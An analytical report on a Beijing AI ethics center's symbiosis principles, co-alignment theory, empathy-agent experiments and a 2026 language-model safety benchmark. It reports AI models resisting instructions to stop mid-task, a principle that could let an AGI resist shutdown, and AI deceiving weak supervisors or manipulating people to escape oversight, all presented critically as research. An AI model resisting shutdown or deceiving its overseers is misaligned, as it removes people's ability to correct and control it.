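Zeng's team found that no government had a plan for existential risk. Zeng has been working on his own answer since at least 2018. He thinks ethics centered on people alone is too narrow, because people and future AI may become members of one society. The center's website also has principles for more immediate problems, such as AI's energy use and its role in war.

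### From human-centered to harmonious AI

Zeng's group included the idea in its 2018 Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles because, according to *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, most other lists of principles don't address how much human society is about to change.

Whether AI can be a member of society depends on what it can become, and the lists in that paper differed on this. IBM wrote that its kind of system would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. If so, it could not be a partner for people to live in harmony with. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian document, promotes the well-being of "all sentient creatures," meaning anything able to feel, which would include an AI that felt pain. Zeng's group also looked beyond people, but it gave AI a larger role than that of a creature in need of protection.

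In his 2020 slides, Zeng arranged visions of AI on a scale from those centered on people to those centered on ecology or the cosmos. He described Harmonious AI as "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis." He also listed three ways to see AI: as a tool, a partner, or a competitor or enemy. He associated the last view mostly with Western countries.

Zeng traces harmony to Confucius. He finds related ideas in *wa*, a Japanese ideal of unity within a group, and in Ubuntu, an African philosophy that he sums up as "I am because we are." His description of *wa* includes conformity, with members putting the community's interests ahead of their own. This leaves open who has to conform when people and AI have different goals.

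Harmony is also the first of China's eight national principles of 2019, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English. The word has a milder meaning there, because AI is still supposed to serve human welfare. Zeng went further in CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), where he contrasted companies' human-centric approaches with China's point of view.

### Who owes what to whom

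Zeng, Lu and Kang Sun turned the idea into 22 duties in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. The center posted the text in January 2023, after the Center for Long-term AI organized the writing.

The drafters write that AGI and superintelligence "have life," while nearly all of today's AI is lifeless "machine intelligence." The future society would also include ordinary people, people with brain implants or similar enhancements, digital copies of people, and both natural and artificial animals and plants.

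The principles don't explain why an AI with human-level ability would also be alive. A program might match people at every kind of mental work and feel nothing. It would count as AGI because of its ability but as machine intelligence because it isn't alive, so it is unclear whether people would owe it anything.

| Subject | What AGI and superintelligence owe people | What people owe AGI and superintelligence |
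|---|---|---|
| Survival | Not to harm people, or stand by while they come to harm | Not to threaten AI's survival as a group, unless it poses an extreme existential risk |
| Privacy | To get explicit consent before using private information | To respect AI's privacy while it poses no actual challenge to human safety |
| Bias | To clear up their own misunderstandings of people | Not to discriminate against higher intelligences |
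| Law | To obey human laws and other constraints | To write laws suited to a society with AI members |
| Creation | To help people become augmented or digital humans if they explicitly need it | To check and verify the AI they build |

The shared duties include respecting each other's autonomy, building trust and protecting the environment. People and AI should also write the society's rules together.

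Some of these duties would be hard to apply in an emergency. Under one of them, an AI should protect its own existence as long as it endangers nobody, unless it breaks the law and a legal decision ends its life. If an engineer notices an AGI behaving strangely and wants to switch it off before it has hurt anyone or a court has ruled on it, this principle seems to give the AGI grounds to resist. Alignment researchers have long worried about this kind of resistance, so it would be odd to design an AI to have it.

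The privacy duty is circular, because people owe an AI privacy only while it is safe, but they may have to inspect it to find out whether it is safe. The drafters add that AI must explain itself well enough to gain human trust, but a deceptive system might also give a convincing explanation.

People also owe AI a version of the Confucian rule that Zeng's group applied to classroom cameras. Most of us wouldn't want someone to rewrite our values, so the rule seems to forbid developers from retraining an AGI that turned out badly. But the duty to check and verify AI would be pointless if nobody could fix the problems found. The drafters don't rank the duties, so the list can't settle such conflicts. They describe the list as a design based on current understanding and expect to revise it.

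Their case for giving people duties rests partly on human self-interest. They argue that if people can't live in harmony with existing forms of life, new and more intelligent forms are less likely to live in harmony with people. That might be true of an AI that learns how to behave from human examples. It is less clear that treating other species well would restrain a system competing with us for land and electricity.

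### The argument for super co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, build a theory of alignment on these principles. The sixteen authors give the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and several other bodies as affiliations, but not the center, so the paper belongs to the sister bodies. It is still the fullest defense of ideas that the center published. The argument has four steps:

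1. People may be unable to supervise AI that is much more capable than they are.
2. Such AI therefore also needs empathy and moral reasoning of its own.
3. It will not simply keep conventional human values.
4. Human values must therefore change too, as people and AI adjust to each other.

**Supervision.** Developers often align a language model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. This stops working when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. One proposed solution is to let weaker AI supervise stronger AI. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model might deceive its weaker supervisor undetected, and that a real superintelligence might have no motive to keep learning from a weaker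 model.

The worry is reasonable, though it applies to some tasks more than others. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. People could supervise a superintelligent mathematician this way, but they would have much more trouble with a superintelligent economist whose mistakes took ten years to appear.

**Empathy.** The plan is to build moral motives in stages. An AI would first get a sense of self, including awareness of its body, its past and the effects of its actions. Theory of mind would come next, along with affective empathy (sharing what others feel). Moral intuition and then moral reasoning are supposed to grow out of these.

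The model for this is the evolution of morality in mammals, whose care for their young gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. But AI has no young to raise, so designers would have to build in some substitute. Mammals are also selective in their care, as when a wolf looks after its pack but eats deer. The authors quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our future under superintelligence to the current situation of gorillas, which are endangered even though humans have plenty of empathy. The authors reply that gorillas never had a chance to shape human minds, while people can still shape AI.

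They also argue that AI trained on human feedback cannot really know good from evil, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They base the last step on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." But Descartes argued that anyone who thinks can be certain of existing, which doesn't show that a system needs a sense of self before it can think.

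Giving AI a self could even be dangerous. Zeng and Bao (2022) warned in *From Virtual Reality to Metaverse* that a conscious digital copy of a person would not be satisfied with being a copy. It might challenge the original, which could eventually lead to existential risk. The two papers are compatible if such a copy would rebel only because people treated it as a tool. But a tool with no self seems safer, because it would have no reason to rebel.

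In the 2023 principles, the drafters expected superintelligence to surpass people in empathy and altruism because it would surpass them at every cognitive function. But being good at reading people doesn't make someone altruistic, as con artists show. The 2025 paper is more careful, warning that AI could use theory of mind to manipulate people and escape oversight. It cites evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in other agents. It therefore calls for outside control as well as empathy, with red lines that AI may never cross.

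### Whether anyone could verify empathy

A caring AI and one that only pretends to care would act alike whenever they thought someone was watching. If caring systems always passed a test and deceptive ones passed 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of real empathy from 50% to only about 51%.

Zeng and colleagues instead propose automated tools that look inside the model, find where its values differ from human values, and correct them. These tools may well work on some systems. But they are outside checks, and the researchers want AI to have empathy because such checks may fail for superintelligence.

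To solve this, the paper proposes teaching AI empathy now, while people can still control it, much as they would teach a child, so that it keeps caring about weaker beings as it grows stronger. The paper cites early experiments with altruistic software agents. But a self-improving AI, unlike a child, might be able to rewrite the part of itself that cares about others. The paper calls for continuous checking and correction, but it gives no mechanism for preserving empathy once people can no longer check.

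### Who decides when human values should change

Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which superintelligence would stay with conventional human values. They expect it to be able and willing to improve on those values, and to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. But an AI that can change its values may not want to. Very few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, and an AI that really cared about people should be just as unwilling to give up its empathy. This weakens the third step of the argument to the extent that the second succeeds.

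Zeng writes in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated set of slides, that alignment with human values is not enough and that human values must adapt as well. The abolition of slavery reflected a change in values that most people consider an improvement, but it doesn't show that the next change will be one, particularly if an AI proposes it. Zeng also notes that self-evolving AI can adapt more easily than people, whose minds change slowly, which sounds like a reason for AI to do most of the adapting.

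The paper is vague about who decides. The part on oversight leaves the "ultimate decision" to humans, but in the part on symbiosis, humans, AGI and superintelligence design the values together over generations. The paper doesn't specify which humans would take part or what would happen if the two sides disagreed. If a superintelligence wanted data centers to have first claim on water during droughts, and 60% of people agreed after talking to it, the paper offers no test for whether this was moral progress or very skilled persuasion.

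If the AI's values were bad, mutual adjustment would mean compromising with them. The authors rely on red lines, constant correction and priority for human interests in moral dilemmas. They concede that there is "no guarantee" of harmony, and that failure on one side would mean failure overall. They think shared values would give superintelligence good reasons to live in harmony with humans, but those reasons would only influence an AI that cared about them. The plan therefore depends on getting AI's values right before it is too powerful to correct, which is also the aim of more conventional alignment researchers.

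Others have made similar proposals. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wants to replace value alignment with "value symbiosis," based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Yamakawa and Endo (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, contrast a "Control Paradigm" with a "Symbiosis Paradigm" in which different kinds of intelligence form ethical norms together. Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, keep the word "symbiotic" but want to make the governance of such AI human-centered again. The choice between these positions matters most if AI can have interests of its own, because otherwise governing it for people's benefit wrongs nobody.

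### Principles for climate, wildlife, war and digital services

The center's applied documents mostly treat AI as a tool and deal with harms that are present or close.

| Subject | Problem | Most concrete duty | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action, April 2022 | AI can help cut emissions but uses energy itself | Choose simpler, lower-energy models where the loss is acceptable | Ten partner institutions, no known government |
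| Biodiversity, August 2022 | AI can damage habitats and wildlife | Assess and publish AI's harm to biodiversity | One university institute reposted the text |
| Metaverse, 2022 | Virtual worlds threaten privacy, mental health and moral judgment | Keep children out of immature products | None known; it is a scholarly paper |
| Military AI, November 2022 | AI could make wars easier to start | Forbid the use of lethal autonomous weapons | None known; still a draft |
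| Digital technology, October 2023 | Fake content, privacy loss and misuse | Label generated content and never hide that a service is non-human | None known; still a draft |

Zeng released the center's *Principles on AI for Climate Action* (2022) at a Tsinghua University symposium, China Daily reported. The principles recommend that developers train models where electricity is relatively cheap, which could backfire because cheap electricity can come from coal. They also encourage green power, but only "where appropriate."

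The ten partners include institutes in Germany, Singapore and South Africa. One belongs to the Institute of Automation, and Zeng is chief scientist of another, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Several partners comment in *What they say about Principles on AI for Climate Actions* (2022). Mark Findlay of Singapore Management University describes people's control of their data in almost the same words as the privacy principle, so he may have helped to write it. No one quoted there promises to measure or reduce their institution's energy use.

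*Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022) is the closest of these documents to the theory of harmony, because its drafters ask AI developers to move from anthropocentrism toward "a more ecocentric approach." Human preferences still affect which species are protected, since endangered species with "close emotional connections with humans" should get particular protection. The drafters also want AI to detect behavior that damages biodiversity and to guide what people consume. Such monitoring would need a privacy principle, but this document, unlike the climate one, has none. I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute where Zeng is chief scientist, reposted the principles in 2022, but his role there makes the repost weak evidence of outside support.

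In the metaverse paper, Zeng and Bao infer from the rubber hand illusion that immersion in a virtual world could disturb people's sense of self and their mental health. In the illusion, a person sees someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, and begins to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. A brief laboratory illusion is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it is a fair reason for caution with children. Zeng and Bao also discuss the "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to a product that each can blame the others. They think a provider remains responsible even for consequences it can't control, and has to change the design.

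The military draft, *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022), comes from the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, which the center announced on its website. It has fifteen short points and does not define a lethal autonomous weapon. Without a definition, if an officer picks an area and a drone picks the targets inside it, one army might call the drone autonomous and another might call it human-controlled. The draft also limits military AI to national defense, but most governments would say their own already meets that limit. The point about avoiding "cognitive overload" is more practical, because an officer who has to approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each and may have only nominal control.

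Governments have also written principles for military AI. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, explains that they did so because no law exists specifically for military AI and the meaning of existing law is uncertain. Unlike the network's draft, governments' principles commit those who command armies, although the humanitarian law the draft refers to is already binding.

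*Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023), which the center drafted with the Center for Long-term AI, requires notice and consent before anyone collects, stores, shares or deletes personal information. Zeng and Bao had warned a year earlier that too many such requests cause "consent fatigue" and shift the work of protecting privacy onto users.

The digital draft also requires human control over technology "at all times and under any circumstances." Nine months earlier, the center had posted principles under which AGI would help write society's rules. These positions are consistent only if the digital draft applies to tools and the symbiosis principles apply to living AI. The draft describes current services as information processing tools, but it does not specify when permanent control would give way to partnership.

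### What principles can do without enforcement

The center's documents have no inspectors or penalties to enforce them. *Chinese Perspectives on AI Ethics* uses the term "soft laws" for texts about values and principles, and "hard laws" for norms and regulations. Soft laws can still be useful, because an employee can cite a principle when objecting to a project, a customer can copy it into a contract, and a legislator can turn it into a rule. The editor of the journal issue that contains Xia's paper argues that ethical governance is more flexible than law and will remain important for a long time. The same issue includes a paper on "ethics washing," in which an organization's ethical commitments are hypocritical or produce no real results.

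A principle's usefulness depends a lot on whether outsiders can tell when someone breaks it. Under the climate principles, developers should reduce energy use "as much as possible while meeting specific needs," but a company can always claim that it needed the larger model. Anyone can open an app and see whether it labels generated pictures, so the labeling duty would be much easier to turn into law. The duty in the biodiversity principles to publish AI's harm falls somewhere in between, because a missing report is easy to notice but the text sets no deadline or method.

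The climate duty could be checked in the same way if developers had to publish how much electricity they used to train each model. Zeng's own laboratory builds AI models, so it could be the first to publish these figures.

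## Experiments with AI agents and tests of language models

Zeng's brain-inspired AI laboratory builds software agents that help other agents. This work is the practical side of the center's third line of research, technical models of ethical AI. One 2022 experiment counts as the center's work because the center posted a summary of it on its website. The later experiments and a large 2026 test of language models are the work of the laboratory and the sister bodies.

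### An agent that predicts danger to others

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, tried to give a software agent the ability to recognize that someone else can't see a danger and warn them. A bystander does this by shouting to a driver who is backing toward a child the driver can't see. The researchers list their affiliations as the Institute of Automation, the academy's university and another academy center, but not the ethics center. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance presented the paper two days after it came out, in a website post titled *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022).

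The agent runs on a spiking neural network. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit passes on a number. In a spiking network, each unit builds up voltage as input arrives, sends out a brief pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then starts again. The voltage V follows this equation:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the resistance, and τ controls how quickly the voltage leaks away. The team set the resting voltage at −75 millivolts, the threshold at −55 and τ at 20 milliseconds. If R × I is a steady 40 millivolts, the unit reaches the threshold in about 14 milliseconds. At 25 millivolts it takes 32 milliseconds, and at 15 it never fires, because the leak cancels the input before the voltage reaches the threshold.

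A connection between two units strengthens when the first fires just before the second and weakens when it fires just after. In much of the network, a reward modeled on the brain chemical dopamine multiplies this change. If the first unit fires 10 milliseconds before the second, the network records a change of 0.925 × exp(−10/20), or about 0.56, which soon fades. A reward of 1 for a correct prediction then strengthens the connection, and a reward of −1 for a wrong one weakens it.

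The agent judges whether someone is in danger in four steps:

1. It works out what the other agent can see, leaving out whatever a wall hides.
2. It classifies the other agent as reckless, experienced or cautious from its recent moves.
3. It predicts the other agent's next move.
4. It judges whether that move is safe.

If the move looks unsafe, the agent blocks it. Otherwise it carries on toward its own goal.

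The test took place on a seven-by-seven grid with randomly placed walls. A bystander and two pedestrians each had to reach a goal. Reckless pedestrians had learned only to get closer to their goals. Experienced ones had also learned to avoid collisions, and cautious ones had learned to keep away from walls as well. The researchers ran 100 random trials with each type of second pedestrian, keeping the bystander and the first pedestrian reckless.

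When the bystander had theory of mind, reckless and experienced pedestrians ran into trouble less often. Cautious ones were rarely in danger anyway, so little changed for them. The paper shows these results only as bar charts, but it gives exact scores for the bystander. The bystander started each trial with 50 points and lost 3 for each step, 40 for a collision and 10 for helping, so reaching its goal in four steps left it with 38 points, or 28 if it helped on the way.

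| Second pedestrian | Bystander's score, new model | Bystander's score, earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Experienced | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Cautious | 37.8 | 36.3 |

If a bystander that doesn't help usually scores about 38, the new model helped in roughly 20 of the 100 trials with a reckless pedestrian, 7 with an experienced one and 2 with a cautious one. The earlier model, which Zeng's group published in 2020, helped in 17 to 20 trials with each type of pedestrian. It assumes that everyone else behaves as the bystander would, which is true of reckless pedestrians, so the two models perform about equally with them.

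The new model therefore seems to help pedestrians less often when they don't need it. But the score measures only how much the bystander loses by helping. A bystander that let everyone crash would score about 38 points, more than either model.

The comparison without theory of mind is also a rather easy test, because it apparently compares a bystander that can step in with one that never does. A harder test would use a bystander with a simple rule, such as stopping anyone who is about to step next to another agent. If that rule prevented as many collisions, the only benefit of theory of mind would be fewer needless interruptions. Another limit, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, is that each trial contained only one risk at a time.

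### Making rescue rewarding

The bystander blocks unsafe moves because the researchers programmed it to. In later work, the group tried to make helping rewarding for the agent itself.

In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) first gave an agent something like pain, which they define as a mismatch between the body state a robot expects and what its sensors report. If a robot expects its arm to be at 30 degrees and someone bends it to 50, the mismatch counts as an injury. The agent learns to connect its pain with the outward signs of pain, and the units that fire for its own pain then also fire when another agent shows those signs. Other units fire only for the agent's own actions, so it can tell whose pain it is. Their listed affiliations are the Institute of Automation and other academy bodies.

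Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, turned this into a motive. (The lead author is Feifei Zhao, whereas Zhuoya Zhao led the theory-of-mind study.) The Institute of Automation was among the funders. In their experiment, Agent A first explores a grid with dangerous squares. In danger it enters a negative emotional state, and its color changes from green to red. It learns to connect the two, so the sight of a red Agent B later sets off A's own negative emotion. That emotion suppresses A's simulated dopamine, which recovers when B is safe and green again. The recovery counts as a reward:

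total reward = task reward + 30 × (S − P)

S is the firing rate of the dopamine units and P is the rate the agent expected. After each step, P moves a fifth of the way toward S. If P is 0.2 and B's rescue raises S to 0.5, A gets a bonus of 30 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 9 points, and P rises to 0.26.

The dilemma is that A has a goal of its own, worth 10 points, and loses 1 point for every step. Rescuing B usually means a detour. The researchers varied A's empathy by suppressing some of its emotion units:

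| Empathy level | Rescues in every 10 episodes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

A started helping when the bonus was more than 47.3% of the bonus and task reward combined, or about 9 points if the task reward is the 10 points for the goal. Agents with moderate empathy also helped less often when the rescue was farther away.

Zhao and colleagues note that people with more empathy also tend to be more altruistic. This is weak evidence that the model works like a human brain, because the empathy setting controls the size of the bonus, and an agent tends to do more of whatever earns it a larger reward.

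The test with faked distress is more informative. The researchers made B pretend to be in trouble half the time, even when it was safe. Over ten trials, a highly empathetic A carried out 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had A check whether B's surroundings were actually dangerous, much as the bystander did in 2022. A was no longer deceived and reached its goal in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect. The same check would not be possible if, for example, someone lied about an emergency over the phone.

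### Clearing snow together

The same study also tested the agents in a group of three that share a grid with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives each agent 6 points but takes 4 from the agent that clears it, leaving that agent with a gain of 2. All three therefore benefit when one of them clears a drift, but each gains more if another agent does it.

The baselines were three methods designed to encourage cooperation and a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning method that estimates the future reward from each action.

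| Method | Snowdrifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| DQN | 4.28 |
| Empathic DQN, which judges another agent's situation as if it were its own | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion, which penalizes unequal rewards | 6.20 |
| Prosocial agents, which share their rewards | 6.71 |
| The new model | 8.5 |

The new model won clearly, but empathy may not account for the whole difference. With empathy set to zero, it cleared only 0.29 drifts, far fewer than the DQN, so the two evidently differ in other ways, including how they learn. The prosocial result is also odd. Clearing a drift earns the group 18 points and deducts 4, so agents that maximized shared reward should clear all ten. The prosocial agents cleared only 6.71, which probably reflects how well they had learned more than their motives.

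More empathy also didn't always produce more work. Agents at 75% empathy cleared less when their partner was at 100%, because they could leave the job to the partner. This result is useful for anyone who plans to put several helpful agents on one task.

The researchers also tried the model on two small humanoid robots. One learned to associate a forced bend of its arm with pain, and called out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other robot's arm. The first robot received the second's joint signals directly instead of seeing the arm bend, which skips the difficult part of recognizing that someone else is hurt.

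### The boy who smashed the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses six small grid worlds based on an old Chinese story, in which a boy named Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The paper's listed affiliations include the laboratory, the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and the Center for Long-term AI, but not the ethics center.

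The agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for each step. The environment itself gives no points for rescuing anyone and deducts none for breaking vats. The agent can also climb into a vat, where it stays stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn what being trapped is like.

To work out what matters to others, the agent uses many made-up reward functions with random values. For each, it records the best result it has found:

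Q(s, a) ← max[Q(s, a), R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, R the random reward, and γ a discount on later rewards. Someone stuck in a vat can't go anywhere, so their prospects are poor under almost any reward function. The agent doesn't need to know what the trapped person wants.

It then compares each action with doing nothing. The empathy bonus is the average improvement in the other person's Q. The side-effect penalty is the average loss in the agent's own Q, counting only the losses. The two enter the total like this:

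total reward = (task reward − α × penalty + β × bonus) / ((α + β) / 2)

Suppose α and β are both 10, and smashing a vat has a penalty of 0.1. If smashing it frees someone and the bonus is 0.6, the total is (−0.01 − 1 + 6)/10, or about 0.5. If the vat is empty, the total is about −0.1, and the agent does better by walking around it.

Four of the six layouts contained a trapped person, and the agent rescued that person more than 99% of the time in each. A plain DQN rescued the person less than 4% of the time in three of these layouts. It did so 98.7% of the time in the fourth, but only because the vat was in its way and smashing it was a shortcut. Empathy DQN, the baseline that evaluates another agent's situation using its own policy, rescued people close to its route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

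The agent was less reliable at sparing empty vats. In one layout without people, 99% of the vats survived. In the other, only 67% did, compared with 50% for the DQN. The paper's illustration shows a path that avoids all the vats, but in some runs the agent evidently still took the shortcut.

This method has two problems outside the grid. First, the agent remembers only the best result it has ever had from an action. This is fine when the same action always has the same effect, but an agent that once crossed a busy road safely without looking would keep rating that action highly. Second, the method treats more options as better. Opening a stair gate would improve the best outcome available to a toddler by letting the toddler reach more of the house, but a parent worries about the likely outcome.

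### Whether this is empathy

All of these agents act on rules or rewards that the researchers wrote. Tong and colleagues describe their agent as aligning itself "autonomously" with human values. It learned to rescue people without a specific reward for rescues, but its training included a bonus for improving someone else's situation. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism doesn't depend on any understanding of human morality.

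Whether the behavior counts as empathy depends on how empathy is defined, and none of the experiments tests whether an agent feels anything. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a separate study of a small network, describes a circuit that helps a partner by processing the partner's distress partly as if it were its own. The paper calls this a "functional analogue" of affective empathy, a term that also fits Feifei Zhao's agent. The word "empathy" fits the 2022 bystander less well, because that agent predicts a collision and applies a rule.

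For safety, it matters more whether the behavior would carry over to a system in use. These small worlds show that certain mechanisms can lead an agent to help where an ordinary reward doesn't, and they let researchers find a flaw such as gullibility with few resources. But a red square or a person in a vat represents distress in these worlds, while someone who writes to a chatbot may hide their distress or not recognize it. The chatbot also has no obvious number to put into the formula as "the other's situation." Feifei Zhao's model is also much smaller, with about 16,000 adjustable parameters compared with 235 billion in one of the language models the group later tested.

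The agents also couldn't rewrite their rewards. The theory of super co-alignment depends on empathy lasting in an AI that might be able to do this, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether it would. The vat figures come from the last 100 training episodes in each layout, so they don't show how the agent would perform in a layout it had never seen. The theory-of-mind study gives somewhat better evidence about performance in new settings, because its test worlds differed from its training worlds.

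It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has repeated these results. Other researchers have built similar systems. *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning* (Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh, 2024) describes a spiking network that learns by watching an expert and inferring its goals. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents cooperate by giving each other gifts while guarding against exploitation. These studies show wider interest in the approach, but they use different methods and don't check the Beijing group's numbers. The vat experiment should be fairly easy to repeat, since the code is public.

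### Testing language models

In February 2026, the group turned to language models in public use, testing 22 from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench*). Zeng and Lu are among the co-authors. The institutions listed on the paper are Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory, the BrainCog lab, the academy's university and Long-term AI, but again not the ethics center.

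The benchmark has 94 categories in three layers. The first covers familiar harms such as privacy violations, hate speech and misinformation, along with risks from AI agents. The second covers science, robots, social behavior, the environment and catastrophic risk, and the third covers industries such as healthcare and finance. For most categories, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model did something unsafe, so lower is better. These are results for five of the models under ordinary questioning:

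| Model | Harmful content | Environment | Robots | Social behavior | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not listed | 1.4 | 9.0 | 40.6 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.3 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 60.6 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |

Most models did well on harmful content, which developers have worked on the longest. Their other scores varied widely by category. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score of all 22 models on catastrophic risk but the worst on robots, a category that measures how often a model goes along with a dangerous instruction. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to control a robot arm.

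Tong and colleagues suggest that making a model better at reasoning can make it less safe. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version specialized for long reasoning, which produced harmful content 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the standard version. But the specialized version was safer on catastrophic risk, at 36.7% compared with 56.3%. Mixed results from one pair of models are weak evidence for a general trade-off between reasoning and safety.

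The group's own test of social behavior has only 140 cases, 20 for each of seven behaviors, so a single answer usually changes a behavior's score by 5 points. The behaviors include flattery, manipulation and bluffing. Bluffing is dishonest in a salary negotiation but part of the game in poker, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing the scenario.

All 13 models in the science test scored between 23% and 30%, and every one exceeded 50% on pharmacy. The researchers take these similar scores as a sign that ordinary scientific questions can draw out restricted knowledge. The scores could also mean that the judge, another language model, counted some legitimate answers about medicines as harmful.

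The measure of "scalable oversight" is probably faulty. The term refers to supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, but the team measured it with a difficult multiple-choice science quiz. A wrong answer on the quiz is a mistake, which is different from evading supervision. The scores are also suspicious. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give 75% wrong answers, and 14 of the 21 models with a score had violation rates between 74% and 79%. It seems unlikely that so many leading models were guessing.

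The catastrophic risk score is an average of seven categories, including self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction and "loss of human agency," which means encouraging people to depend on AI for their thinking and decisions. Loss of human agency had the highest average score, with 17 of the 22 models above 80%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 91% in this category, and without it the model's catastrophic risk score would fall from 28% to about 18%. Overreliance on chatbots could become a catastrophe if it weakened a whole society's judgment, but it is mostly a present harm, and the average gives it the same weight as power-seeking.

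The catastrophic risk tests also consist of questions about imagined scenarios, and GPT-4o judges the answers. Doubao-Seed-1.8 failed every self-replication case, but this doesn't show that it could copy itself to another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on similar tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that fixed tests can't capture what happens when people use AI repeatedly over a long period.

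Models can also appear safer in their answers than in their behavior. GPT-5.2 scored 0%, the best possible result, on power-seeking and loss of control, a category that includes resisting shutdown. In another test, the researchers gave models long tasks with strong incentives to finish, then told them to stop. GPT-5.2 failed 100% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time. The second test is more relevant to an operator who needs to halt a model mid-task.

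## International partnerships and advisory work

Researchers in Beijing did nearly all the work on agents and benchmarks. For ethics and policy, Zeng's group has looked for partners abroad. Its closest partner is at Cambridge, and together they produced a paper with a clear, testable argument. The center also runs two expert networks, which exist mainly as websites. Zeng has sat on expert groups at UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations. Those groups' documents matter more than anything the center publishes alone, but they have many authors.

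### The China-UK centre

ChinUK, the joint centre with Cambridge, opened in Beijing in November 2019. According to the center's launch notice, ChinUK aimed to support exchanges and joint work between Chinese and British scholars who study the ethics and effects of AI. Huw Price of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with a vice-president of the Institute of Automation. A British Embassy official and the deputy director of a research center at China's Ministry of Science and Technology attended the launch.

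The partners' best-documented activity is a series of three workshops on cooperation between cultures. Price and his Cambridge colleague Yang Liu organized the first in July 2019, before ChinUK officially opened. The second was the December 2021 workshop with Tsinghua University. The third was on 9 December 2022, according to *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge research group.

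Zeng chaired the 2022 workshop with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a program director at the Leverhulme Centre. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), published by the center, lists eight invited speakers, including a Brazilian diplomat, a UNESCO official based in Beijing, and the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics, who also worked for the bank Sberbank. The panel discussed countries' shared values, risky uses of AI, and each country's priorities. The organizers posted recordings but apparently no joint conclusions.

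ChinUK has probably stopped operating under its own name. The latest activities on its page date from 2021, the year Price stepped down as co-director and Ó hÉigeartaigh took over. Neither notice of the 2022 workshop mentions ChinUK. The center still mentions it in its self-description, but organizations often leave such descriptions unchanged for years.

The partnership has continued in other forms. On 29 October 2025, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) in Beijing. The Alliance of International Science Organizations (ANSO), which covers countries in China's Belt and Road program, hosts the network. ANSO (2025) presents AIR Net as an open platform for researchers worldwide, particularly in the Global South. But 22 of the 30 expert members listed in AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and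 Governance* (2025) work in mainland China or Hong Kong.

In that founding statement, the two co-chairs ask researchers to think long term, to warn of ethical risks, to advise governments and to help the public understand AI. Few researchers would object to these requests, which don't commit the members to anything specific.

### Cooperating without agreeing on values

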